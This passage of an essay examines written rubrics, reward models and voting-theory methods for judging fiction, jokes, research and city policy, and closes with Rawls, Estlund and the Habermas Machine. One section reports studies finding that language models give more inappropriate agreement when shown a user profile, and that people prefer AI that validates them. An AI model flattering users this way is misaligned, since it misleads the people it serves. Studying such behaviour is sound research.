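Spangher and colleagues describe humour inconsistently. In their introduction, they group it with fiction and peer review among the fields that are hardest to capture in words, but in a footnote they say that jokes "truly can be explained in words". They found that criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in joke upvotes. This is the top of the range they give for the harder fields, so the two descriptions are barely compatible. But in their recommendations, they list humour with fiction and music as fields where putting the shared meaning into words might destroy it. Their own measurements give this speculation little support.

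The result for jokes may also be less impressive than it looks. One of the two strongest criteria was "virality/shareability", which comes close to asking the judge to predict the votes. The other, whether the joke misdirects the listener before a reveal, is more informative about what makes a joke good.

Public comments on US regulations are the part of the dataset closest to policy. Federal agencies must generally invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. Spangher and colleagues used about 9,500 comments to predict which would get a response. The trained model beat the criteria by only about 0.02 in AUC, compared with 0.12 for story upvotes, and simple programs provided most of the predictive power. Results for whether an agency agreed with a comment were too unstable to interpret. The criteria scored 0.612 or 0.524 depending on how the researchers divided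 the data, and the trained model scored 0.566 on one set of comments and 0.639 on another.

The kind of comment that gets an answer therefore seems fairly easy to describe. But an agency may answer a comment because it raises a legal objection, even if the comment is wrong about the policy. People did not judge whether a regulation was good in any of the tasks.

### More judges, larger gaps

The gap also depends on who makes the decision. Written criteria captured the choices of expert editors and prize juries best and popular votes worst. In fiction, the criteria predicted "best of" lists as well as the trained model did, but captured only 57% of the preference in upvotes. In academic research, they captured 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

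The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. People acquire it by taking part in a group, and the group's norms change too often for anyone to write them all down.

A crowd might mix many standards, which one list of criteria would describe badly. Spangher and colleagues tested a version of this idea by building separate rubrics for subfields in eight tasks, and the gaps did not close. That result counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since two fans of horror stories can want different things. The correlation is moderate and comes from existing data, so it cannot show that adding judges to a decision would widen the gap.

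### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is what people know but cannot put into words, such as how to keep their balance on a bicycle. Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They define the gap as whatever the trained model predicts and the criteria do not, and they argue for the tacit interpretation by ruling out alternatives. Their evidence against some alternatives is good, since the gap remained when they used better judges, more criteria and other ways of combining the scores. But no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might name something that the automatic search missed.

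Some of the gap may also come from what the judge could see. Two people looked for common features in texts that scored much higher with the trained model than with the criteria. They most often noticed clear writing or a twist, and in about a fifth of the texts, novelty or a lack of it. Novelty can be easy to state, as in "nobody on this forum has used this idea before". A judge who reads one story cannot check that, whereas the trained model has learned from thousands. Spangher and colleagues count this knowledge as part of learning a culture, but lacking it is a different problem from having no words for a quality.

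Whatever the cause, the gap affects which works get chosen. When the criteria and the trained model picked different winners from the same group, people's actual choice matched the model's pick 4.4 times as often as the criteria's for citations of academic papers, and 1.5 times as often for story upvotes.

The criteria and the trained model also produced different ratings for stories by AI models. For a prompt about a necromancer, a scene between a master and an apprentice scored higher on the criteria, with full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The trained model gave a higher score to a first-person account with the opposite marks. Across the stories it rated, the trained model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Training with a rubric might therefore lead to stories with plenty of plot and little voice. This is only a prediction, because Spangher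 and colleagues did not run that training and no readers judged the AI stories.

### Concepts that people share and models cannot pass on

A rubric works only if the judge understands its words as the author meant them. A companion study, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tested how well language models can pass a concept to each other. One model labeled a set of texts according to a prompt, for example by whether each joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the texts and labels but not the prompt, and wrote a prompt meant to reproduce the labels. The researchers then applied both prompts to new texts and measured how closely the labels matched. They did this for about 1,200 concepts with models of different sizes, and extrapolated to estimate how well larger models could do.

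Models could already pass on concepts that depend on a small part of the text, such as a surprise ending. The extrapolation suggests that stronger models will be able to pass on concepts that depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent. But for concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", improvement seemed to level off before models could pass them on reliably. Giving examples instead of explanations didn't help much.

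People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models seemed unable to transmit. The limits therefore depend on the reader, and a criterion that is useless to an LLM judge may work well for a panel of comedians. The extrapolation also assumes that current trends continue, so it may miss some improvements in future models.

People may largely share a test for "comic voice", as for Sibley's "delicate", but be unable to state it in a form a model can use. Better wording or a better judge might solve that problem, but neither would settle which of the city's two memos is better, because the advocate and the planner want different things.

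### Why write the criteria down anyway

The main argument for training on a rubric, even when a trained model predicts people's choices better, is that people can inspect, contest and revise it. Because the criteria were written down, Mahmoud and colleagues could discover that 90.2% of the weight went to including things. If a city publishes its rubric, the planner can object to one label and recalculate the result. With a reward model, the planner can edit a memo and see how the score changes, but can't find the line that undervalues new homes and propose a different one.

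Better prediction is not always an advantage, either. The trained model's extra accuracy can come from unwritten good taste, but it can also come from a prejudice that nobody would defend. Spangher and colleagues had to search for irrelevant features that their trained models had learned from. In a written rubric, any reader could see that a criterion such as posting at a busy time of day was absurd.

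Written criteria also show where judges disagree, which a single overall score would hide. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present software that has a judge assess each criterion separately and give a reason. They used it to compare AI research assistants on 931 criteria. Two judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but only about 15% of those about depth or listing items. Both ranked Google's assistant above OpenAI's, but the difference was statistically significant in only one judge's scores.

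This defence has limits. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a judge's stated reasons are rationalisations and cannot replace human review. Judges may also ignore the criteria, as in the experiment where reversing a rubric's meaning changed only a minority of verdicts. If so, people would be arguing about a document that has little effect on the score.

The case for rubrics is stronger in policy than in art. A city owes its residents reasons they can challenge, even if a trained score would predict their votes more accurately. Someone choosing a story mostly wants to enjoy it, and loses little if nobody can explain the recommendation.

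Even a detailed public code leaves room for judgement. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho, one of their co-authors, on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Adding rules did not fix this, but peer review reduced it. The shared code at least gave the inspectors something definite to discuss. For a contested policy, people would first have to agree on who should write the rubric, which is a question about fair procedure.

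## Combining evaluators who disagree

Developers usually build a reward model by showing people pairs of outputs, asking which they prefer, and training the model to predict the answers. This avoids any argument over who should write the rubric. People with different standards give conflicting answers, but the model must give each output a single score. The usual method of combining the answers into scores works like a voting rule, though few developers chose it as one.

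### From many comparisons to one score

Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point should win 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

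The formula has no term for individual evaluators. If 55 people prefer one story and 45 prefer another, the model rates the stories as close in quality, just as it would for one reader who can't decide. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe such training methods as implicit voting rules, which operate even when designers mean to stay neutral.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what voting theory has found out about this rule. Their central theorem is that, under ideal conditions, the trained scores put responses in the same order as their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over evaluators and rival responses. The theorem covers one prompt at a time and assumes that:

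1. Developers know the true share of the population that prefers each response to each other response.
2. The model can give any response any score, whatever scores it gives the others.
3. The rivals in the Borda score come from the same mix of responses that people compared in training.
4. Some set of finite scores fits best. (If one response won every comparison, the fit would keep improving as its score rose.)

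If the model predicted too few wins for a story, raising the story's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, each story's predicted share of wins must equal its actual share, which is its Borda score. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the model's scores and the Borda scores rank the stories in the same order. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in 1929 while working out how to rank players in tournaments.

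Real training only approximates these conditions. People compare a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and changing one of a neural network's scores also changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that, because of the second problem, training may rank response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A. This can happen when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons get that pair wrong.

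### Three stories and a hundred readers

Suppose D is an experimental story, M is a competent conventional one, and E is a clumsier version of M. Of 100 readers, 55 rank them D, M, E. The other 45 dislike experiments and rank them M, E, D.

| Story | Preferred to D | Preferred to M | Preferred to E | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| M | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| E | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

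D beats each of the others by 55 votes to 45, but M has the highest Borda score. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put M about 0.53 above D, and D about 0.99 above E. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of readers will prefer M to D, but only 45% do.

Training a model on these scores widens the gap. In the standard method, the trained model's chance of writing a response is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the model originally wrote each kind of story a third of the time, it will write M 55% of the time when β is 1. When β is 5, it will write M 93% of the time and D, the story most readers like best, only 7% of the time.

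M leads because of its comparisons with E. All the readers prefer M to E, while only 55% prefer D to E. If we count a comparison between two copies of the same story as a tie, M comes top only when stories like E make up more than a tenth of the sample. A developer who filtered out weak stories before asking for comparisons could make D the winner without any reader changing their mind.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem, since several paraphrases of one answer change the mix of competing answers. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. Somebody must decide which responses count as similar, and two critics might well disagree about whether E is just another version of M.

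### Does averaging favour bland work?

Critics of the Borda rule have long complained that it favors work that many people find acceptable over work that some love and others hate. The three stories fit this description, since everyone ranks M first or second and 45 readers rank D last.

Those 45 readers could reply that M is the better choice for the group. That depends on how strongly people feel, which a ranking does not record. If the first group would give D 10 out of 10 and M 8, and the second would give M 10 and D 0, M averages 8.9 and D 5.5. If the first group would instead give D 10 and M 2, and the second would give M 5 and D 4, D averages 7.3 and M about 3.4. The rankings can be the same in both cases. Asking each person for more than one comparison, or recording how long they take to choose, can reveal some of the missing information.

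Whether the charge holds also depends on how developers prepare the data. Many first take a majority vote on each pair of responses and train only on the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. D wins two, M one and E none, so D comes first. This seemingly routine step can therefore determine whether an experimental or a conventional story ranks first.

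Image models provide some evidence of bland taste in practice. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 ordinary image descriptions to include things people usually avoid, such as blur, clashing colours or gloom. They then tested whether reward models scored an image that matched the new description higher than a conventionally attractive one. HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences, did so 38% of the time, compared with 91% for CLIP, an older model that only matches images with text. In another test, the images differed mainly in the emotion on someone's face. When the description specified an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than a happy one only 19% of the time.

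Averaging may not explain HPSv3's taste, because its developers trained it only on pairs where they had more than 95% confidence in the annotators' shared verdict. This excluded most of the disagreements, and discarding disputed work can produce bland taste just as averaging can. The experiment also tests a narrower question than whether D should beat M, because the user had explicitly asked for the unusual image. Guo and colleagues accept that people have average tastes, and point out that some image generators can make conventionally attractive pictures and still follow requests for ugly ones.

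The wording of the question also affects how people rank images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that training image models on human preferences made the faces they generated more attractive and less varied. Attractiveness influenced people's rankings less when they ranked images by fidelity than by aesthetic preference.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

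Majority voting has its own problem. Suppose three councillors can fund only one project:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Park | Buses |
| Ben | Park | Buses | Library |
| Cleo | Buses | Library | Park |

Two of the three councillors prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the buses, and two prefer the buses to the library. Each councillor's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

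Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same pattern in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. To predict that two-thirds of people prefer the library to the park, the Bradley-Terry model must score the library about 0.69 higher. The park must also score 0.69 above the buses, and the buses 0.69 above the library, which would put the library about 2.1 above itself. The model fits best when it gives all three the same score.

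Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank responses at random, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as responses are added. But people don't rank at random. For example, nearly everyone puts a story that breaks off halfway near the bottom. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters, and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects on a language-model benchmark. This is weak evidence of how often human readers produce cycles, because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count, and accurate models are often slow.

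The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Arrow's theorem says that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking without cycles and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
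- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda rule fails the second condition. Suppose the 45 conventional readers come to prefer D to E but still put M first. D's Borda score rises to 0.775, above M's 0.725, although no reader has changed how they rank D against M.

Arrow's theorem allows good voting rules when preferences are restricted. For example, if each resident has a favourite level for a rent cap and likes other levels less the further they are from it, majority preferences never form a cycle. With an odd number of residents, the median resident's favourite beats every other level in a majority vote. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that groups can't make sensible decisions, but it doesn't imply that, or that cycles are common, or that all voting rules are equally bad.

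The theorem also applies only to rankings. Averaging ratings from 1 to 7 uses more information and can avoid its result, but only by assuming that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which is doubtful when some raters are more generous than others.

### Scores for responses that divide people

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well automated scores match human ratings when people disagree. They built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer. For each of 50 requests, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 responses and 25 human verdicts on each of 10 pairs of responses. They compared these human judgments with the scores of 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges.

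The automated scores matched the average human rating less well for responses that divided people and among responses of similar average quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems are poorly calibrated for such responses. For example, people may rate two answers equally highly on average, while a reward model scores one far above the other and so trains the next model to prefer it.

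Some of the drop would probably occur with any judge. Responses with similar averages leave little variation to predict, just as people's ratings of middling faces mostly reflected private taste. The average of 25 widely spread ratings is also less precise than the average of 25 similar ones, and the most disputed 2% of the 750 rated responses is only 15 responses. A useful comparison would be how well a second group of 25 people predicts the first group's averages.

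The paper is better known for a separate claim that different models write strikingly similar things. Its main example is that 25 models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. In their own sample, about 80% of responses compared time to a river, but the rest made dozens of other comparisons. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas passed the similarity threshold taken from the original paper. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not settled whether models are too alike, and they did not test the finding about ratings.

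### Several scores instead of one

Developers have several alternatives to a single averaged score. With the three stories, they would lead a strongly trained model to write different things:

| Method | What it produces | Story the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | One score for everyone | M |
| Reward ensemble | Several scores, each with a weight | D 55% of the time, M 45% |
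| Chosen jury | The verdict of selected people | D or M, depending on the jury |
| Judge per person | A separate score for each reader | D for 55 readers, M for 45 |
| Nash learning | A model trained without scores | D |

Reward ensembles and personal judges are forms of pluralistic alignment, which means training or designing AI to represent several standards instead of one averaged standard.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a test for ensembles of reward models. For any two responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first should match the share of people who do. The calibration error is the squared difference between the two, averaged across pairs. For the three stories, an ensemble could give a weight of 0.55 to a model that ranks them D, M, E and 0.45 to one that ranks them M, E, D. This ensemble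 has an error of zero. The best single ranking, D, M, E, has an error of (0.45² + 0.45² + 0²) / 3 = 0.135.

Ensembles are themselves easier to check than to produce. Given the true percentages for a finite set of responses, anyone can check an ensemble by adding up weights. But unless P equals NP, no fast method can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt. Approximate ensembles can be small, since one with error ε needs a number of reward models roughly proportional to 1/ε.

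Halpern and colleagues built ensembles by adding one reward model at a time, training each to correct the errors of those before it. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single ranking could achieve, and gains tapered off at around six models. One of the datasets used scores from models instead of human votes.

This is a low bar, because an ordinary reward model predicts both percentages and a ranking. For the three stories, the Bradley-Terry model's predictions have an error of only about 0.03, even though it puts M first. The researchers judge reward models by their rankings because training mostly depends on which response scores higher. That is reasonable, but they did not train writers on the ensembles or ask whether people liked the results.

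The reward models in an ensemble don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of a group ranks three poems X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Each poem wins 50% of its comparisons, and Y is the compromise. If the halves instead rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, X is the compromise, but the percentages are the same, so an ensemble trained on percentages can't distinguish the two groups.

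Developers also have to decide how to use an ensemble. A system could show an answer from each model, merge the answers into a consensus statement, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. Random choice would suit an app that writes stories, but a city has to settle on one policy about rent caps. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer may be better than one that mirrors the population.

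### Choosing a jury

Developers can choose whose verdicts count instead of averaging the verdicts of everyone who labeled the data. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes a system that predicts how each annotator would judge an item, then combines the predictions for a jury whose make-up the developer specifies. When practitioners chose diverse juries to classify toxic comments, 14% of the verdicts changed.

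Some developers have artistic reasons for choosing whose preferences to train on. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the team behind the image model Flux Krea, who argue that large and varied data help with goals like accurate anatomy, but that mixing different people's tastes makes a worse target for style. Someone who loves fashion photography and someone who loves minimalist drawing could each get a model that excels at their favourite style, but a model trained on both their preferences might satisfy neither. The team therefore trained Flux Krea on their own taste. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it followed unusual requests better than the other Flux models they tried. That may be because the team started from a version with less preference training, so the result is only weak evidence for choosing one taste.

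A chosen jury makes the standard explicit, but a small one can still give unpredictable results. A jury of three drawn at random from the 100 readers would prefer D to M only about 57% of the time.

### A judge for each person

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared personalized and aggregate judges on 307 AI-generated product ideas based on patents. Experts in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry gave about 3,100 scores on six criteria. They used the same rubric but often agreed no more than chance would predict. For technical validity, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03 among the language-technology experts and −0.28 among the chemists.

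The researchers then gave language models up to nine earlier scores as examples and had them predict a particular expert's score for a new idea. A personal judge received examples from that expert, while a pooled judge received examples from other experts. For most criteria and model sizes, the personal judges came closer to the expert's scores.

Part of this advantage comes from learning how strict an expert is. One expert gave a system for customising medical records 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personal judge also gave it 2, while the pooled judge gave it 4, although the two judges described the idea similarly. To see whether the judges had learned more than strictness, we can check what share of the ideas in each expert's top half the judge also put in its own top half. Guessing would give about 50%.

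| Criterion | Pooled judge | Personal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| Need validity | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

Personal judges did much better on technical validity and market size, but worse on innovativeness. Experts agreed more about innovativeness than about most other criteria (alpha was 0.33 among the language-technology experts and 0.46 among the chemists), so examples from other people may have been more useful there. Even the best personal judge in the table missed a third of the expert's favourites. Some of these misses may come from noise in the expert's scores that no judge could predict, but this can't be measured because no expert scored the same idea twice.

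Most people will not supply enough scores to train a separate model. *PIPE*, a method for image generators, gets round this by treating each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few basic types of user:

r(person, image) = λ₁r₁(image) + λ₂r₂(image) + … + λₖrₖ(image)

For each new person, the system only has to learn the weights λ from their choices between pairs of images. This is similar to describing the tenants' advocate and the city planner by how much weight they give to affordability and supply. The system will still make poor predictions for someone whose taste doesn't resemble any mix of the basic types.

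### Training without a score

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model on preferences between pairs of responses, without giving each response a score. Two versions of the model answer the same prompt, and the version whose answer people would prefer wins. Training aims for a model that no other model can beat more than half the time on average.

For the councillors' projects, that means choosing each project a third of the time. A model that always chose the library would get only a third of the votes against one that always chose the buses, but the random choice gets half against any rival. For the three stories, Nash learning always chooses D, which beats both of the others, however many stories like E are in the sample, so the 45 conventional readers always get their last choice. The method's output can reflect a cycle, but when one option has majority support against every other,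 it gives the minority no share of the output.

Nash learning has a better worst case than the Borda rule. The survey by Halpern and colleagues measures this by dividing the highest average satisfaction that any model could achieve by what the trained model achieves. The worst-case ratio depends on η, which represents how reliably people pick the response they value more. When η is large, the ratio for Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no rule that uses the same comparisons can guarantee a lower ratio. The Borda winner's worst-case ratio is at least η and possibly as much as a multiple of η². Both worst cases get worse as η grows because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how much they prefer it. These worst-case results don't show which method would please a typical group of readers more.

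### Personal standards and flattery

A system that aims for one person's approval may learn to flatter that person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people prefer and trust AI that validates them unconditionally.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated flattery from deserved agreement. In three datasets of human preferences, the preferred response was more often the more validating one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. Personal information had a clearer effect. Putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made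 little difference. The users were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that stored user profiles increased agreement in several models, but not all. It argues that models can adapt to people without mirroring them, for example by considering how someone sees themselves while still giving constructive advice.

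The judges in the business study had less opportunity to flatter because they predicted what an expert would think of somebody else's idea. The risk of flattery is greater when a poet's own approval decides how a system should judge the poet's work. For policy, a personal judge could weigh goals the way someone does without adopting that person's forecasts. The tenants' advocate can reasonably ask for a score that puts affordability first, but not for one that assumes a rent cap will not affect construction just because the advocate believes it.

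### Who decides which standards count

With all these methods, someone still has to choose the evaluators. HPSv3's annotators had to pass a test of how well they agreed with professional artists, and nearly 89% of them were between 18 and 40. In the example of the three stories, the 55 to 45 split depends on which readers the developer recruited. If eleven fans of D had dropped out, M would have beaten it by 45 votes to 44, and Nash learning would have switched from D to M.

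Developers who build an ensemble must also decide whether to include reward models that represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outlying models without losing much calibration. They define outliers by how often their judgments differ from the population's. Removing them helps to exclude standards that most people would find abhorrent, but it could also exclude the views of early admirers of Expressionism, which most people rejected at first.

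Personal judges make such choices less pressing for fiction, since each reader can have a different story. But if D, M and E were rent policies, the city would have to adopt one for everyone. From the same 100 rankings, a standard reward model would score M highest, while D would win a majority vote, so residents who disagreed about rent would also have reason to disagree about the voting rule.

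## Fair procedures in place of a correct answer

Residents who will never agree on the best rent policy may still agree that their city chose one fairly. That could give the policy's opponents a reason to accept it, though it would not make the policy good.

In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls describes three ways a fair procedure can relate to a right result. In perfect procedural justice, there is a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce a result that meets it. His example is a group dividing a cake. They agree that equal slices are fair, and they have one person cut the cake and take the last slice. That person will cut it equally to avoid being left with a small slice.

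A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict defendants only if they committed the crime, which is a fact about what happened before the trial. But no set of rules guarantees a correct verdict, so a properly run trial may still convict an innocent person.

Rawls illustrates pure procedural justice with gambling. If people make a series of fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, the money each ends up with is fair, or at least not unfair. Nothing apart from the bets determines who should have won.

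| Procedural justice | Example | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Cutting a cake | Known, and the procedure always meets it |
| Imperfect | Criminal trial | Exists, but no procedure applies it reliably |
| Pure | Fair bets | None apart from the procedure |

People may disagree about what kind of procedure a vote on rent policy is. Rawls points out that utilitarians, who judge institutions by how much satisfaction they produce, have an independent standard and so see those institutions as imperfect procedures. A resident who trusts cost-benefit analysis would likewise see the vote as an unreliable way to find the policy with the highest total. A resident who thinks no set of weights is correct may see it as a pure procedure. Both can accept the result, but only the first can say a properly run vote got the answer wrong.

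### Checking the record

Even when no test of the outcome exists, people can check whether everyone followed the procedure. We can write this test as F(h), where h is the record of what happened. F can be shared, fixed in advance and easy to state, which are three of the four properties the checking argument needs. It lacks the fourth, that the work itself determines the test's result, because nobody can apply F by inspecting the winning poem or policy.

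Rawls insists that people must actually carry out a pure procedure for its result to be fair. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so if "could have" were enough, a thief could justify keeping a stolen wallet. Two people may hold the same amount of money when only one of them got it fairly, and telling them apart requires a record of how each got it.

In 2019 the jury for the Booker Prize, a British award for novels, split the prize between Margaret Atwood and Bernardine Evaristo, although the rules forbade it. Someone who has read neither book can confirm that the jury broke this rule. They could also check whether the judges declared conflicts of interest and counted the votes correctly, but none of these checks would show which novel was better.

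English courts check public consultations in much the same way. A public body must consult while it can still change its mind, explain its proposal well enough for people to respond, give them enough time, and conscientiously consider their answers. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court found that the London borough of Haringey had consulted unlawfully on a plan to cut council tax support for poorer residents. The borough hadn't told residents about other ways to cover its loss of funding, so the court did not have to decide whether the plan was good.

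Some of these requirements are harder to check than others. Minutes can show that councillors received a summary of the responses, but not that they read it with open minds. A consultation can also be fully documented even if officials had made the decision months earlier.

### Whether fairness is enough

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) that if fairness alone made democratic decisions legitimate, a city could choose between two rent policies by tossing a coin, since a coin toss is fair. Most people would object, so they must want more from a procedure than fairness.

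Defenders of fair procedures may want a debate before the decision, so Estlund imagines a community that debates an issue at length and then picks at random from all the options that still have any support. Everyone has had a fair chance to argue, yet an option with one supporter is as likely to win as an option with thousands. Preferring a vote because it responds to good reasons assumes a standard for judging reasons that doesn't depend on the procedure.

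In Estlund's view, a legitimate procedure must be fair, must do better than chance at finding good decisions, and must be the best such procedure that people can defend to all reasonable citizens. Its individual decisions can still be wrong. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) compares this to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because they think the jury was wrong, but nobody would have to respect verdicts in this way if juries decided at random. Estlund doesn't conclude that experts should rule, because citizens may reasonably doubt that a supposed expert knows best.

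Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defends legitimacy without an independent standard. Peter replies that a coin toss leaves out what people learn from deliberating, which can change what they want, which problems they notice and which options they consider. Theories that assume a correct answer also tend to treat people who still disagree as mistaken, when their dissent may reveal something the majority has missed. Peter therefore wants procedures to be fair in how people share and criticise ideas as well as in how they vote, and borrows four conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino:

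- There are recognised public places for criticism.
- People on both sides respond to criticism.
- People argue by reference to public standards, which they can also revise.
- Wealth and power do not give anyone's views extra authority.

Peter better explains why a city should keep listening to people who lost the vote. But Estlund's argument about reasons applies here too, because if residents learn from a debate, we can ask what makes their new views better than their old ones. Peter answers that a belief counts as knowledge because of the process that produced it. This answer is consistent, but it offers little to someone who thinks a fair and thoughtful debate has ended in an injustice.

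Estlund's condition is hard to apply in practice because showing that a procedure beats chance requires some cases where the right answer is known. A city could compare a citizens' panel's rent forecasts with later rents, but that comparison would not show how much weight the panel should give to tenants' savings and landlords' losses.

People who would object to choosing the Booker Prize winner by lottery presumably think that juries can recognise quality. But a lottery may be reasonable once reviewers have rejected the weak entries. Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded some small grants by lottery among applications that its reviewers judged good enough. This resembles Estlund's random choice after a debate, and it makes sense if reviewers agree about faults but can't reliably rank the remaining applications.

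### When people disagree about the procedure

Residents may disagree about the voting rule as well as about rent. They could vote on the rule, but that vote would need its own rule, and so on. Critics conclude that a fair procedure only moves the dispute from rent to the choice of procedure.

Estlund replies that a procedure only has to satisfy every "qualified" point of view, not everyone. Someone who rejects all laws because he insists on being king has no claim to be satisfied. In harder cases, people will also disagree about who is qualified.

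Longino's third condition suggests a different reply. Standards are open to scrutiny too, so people can follow a rule while arguing for a better one, as legislatures do when they amend their own procedures. But a group that the current rule keeps out of power may never get the chance to change it.

Choosing the rule early also helps. If the city fixes its voting rule before anyone has submitted a housing plan, the tenants' advocate and the planner can't simply pick the rule that favours their plan. The same rule may also apply to many later decisions, some of which will go in their favour. A permanent minority benefits less, because it can predict that it will usually lose under majority rule.

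The objection is right that no procedure is neutral, but people may still disagree less about procedures than about results. Researchers can also measure whether people accept what a procedure produces.

### Statements that a group can endorse

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI system that writes statements for people who disagree about a political question. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

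Groups typically had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines these predictions to choose a few.
3. The members rank those statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each person privately criticises the winner.
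5. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank them again.

The members' own votes in steps 3 and 5 matter for Rawls's condition. If developers relied only on the predicted rankings, they would have a statement that the group could have chosen but did not actually choose.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate, offering a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than a skilled negotiator.

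Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion with unanimous opinions rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but minority opinions still influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

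In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This is good evidence that they accepted the statements, but weaker evidence that they would accept a decision, because their endorsements had no consequences. A separate assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

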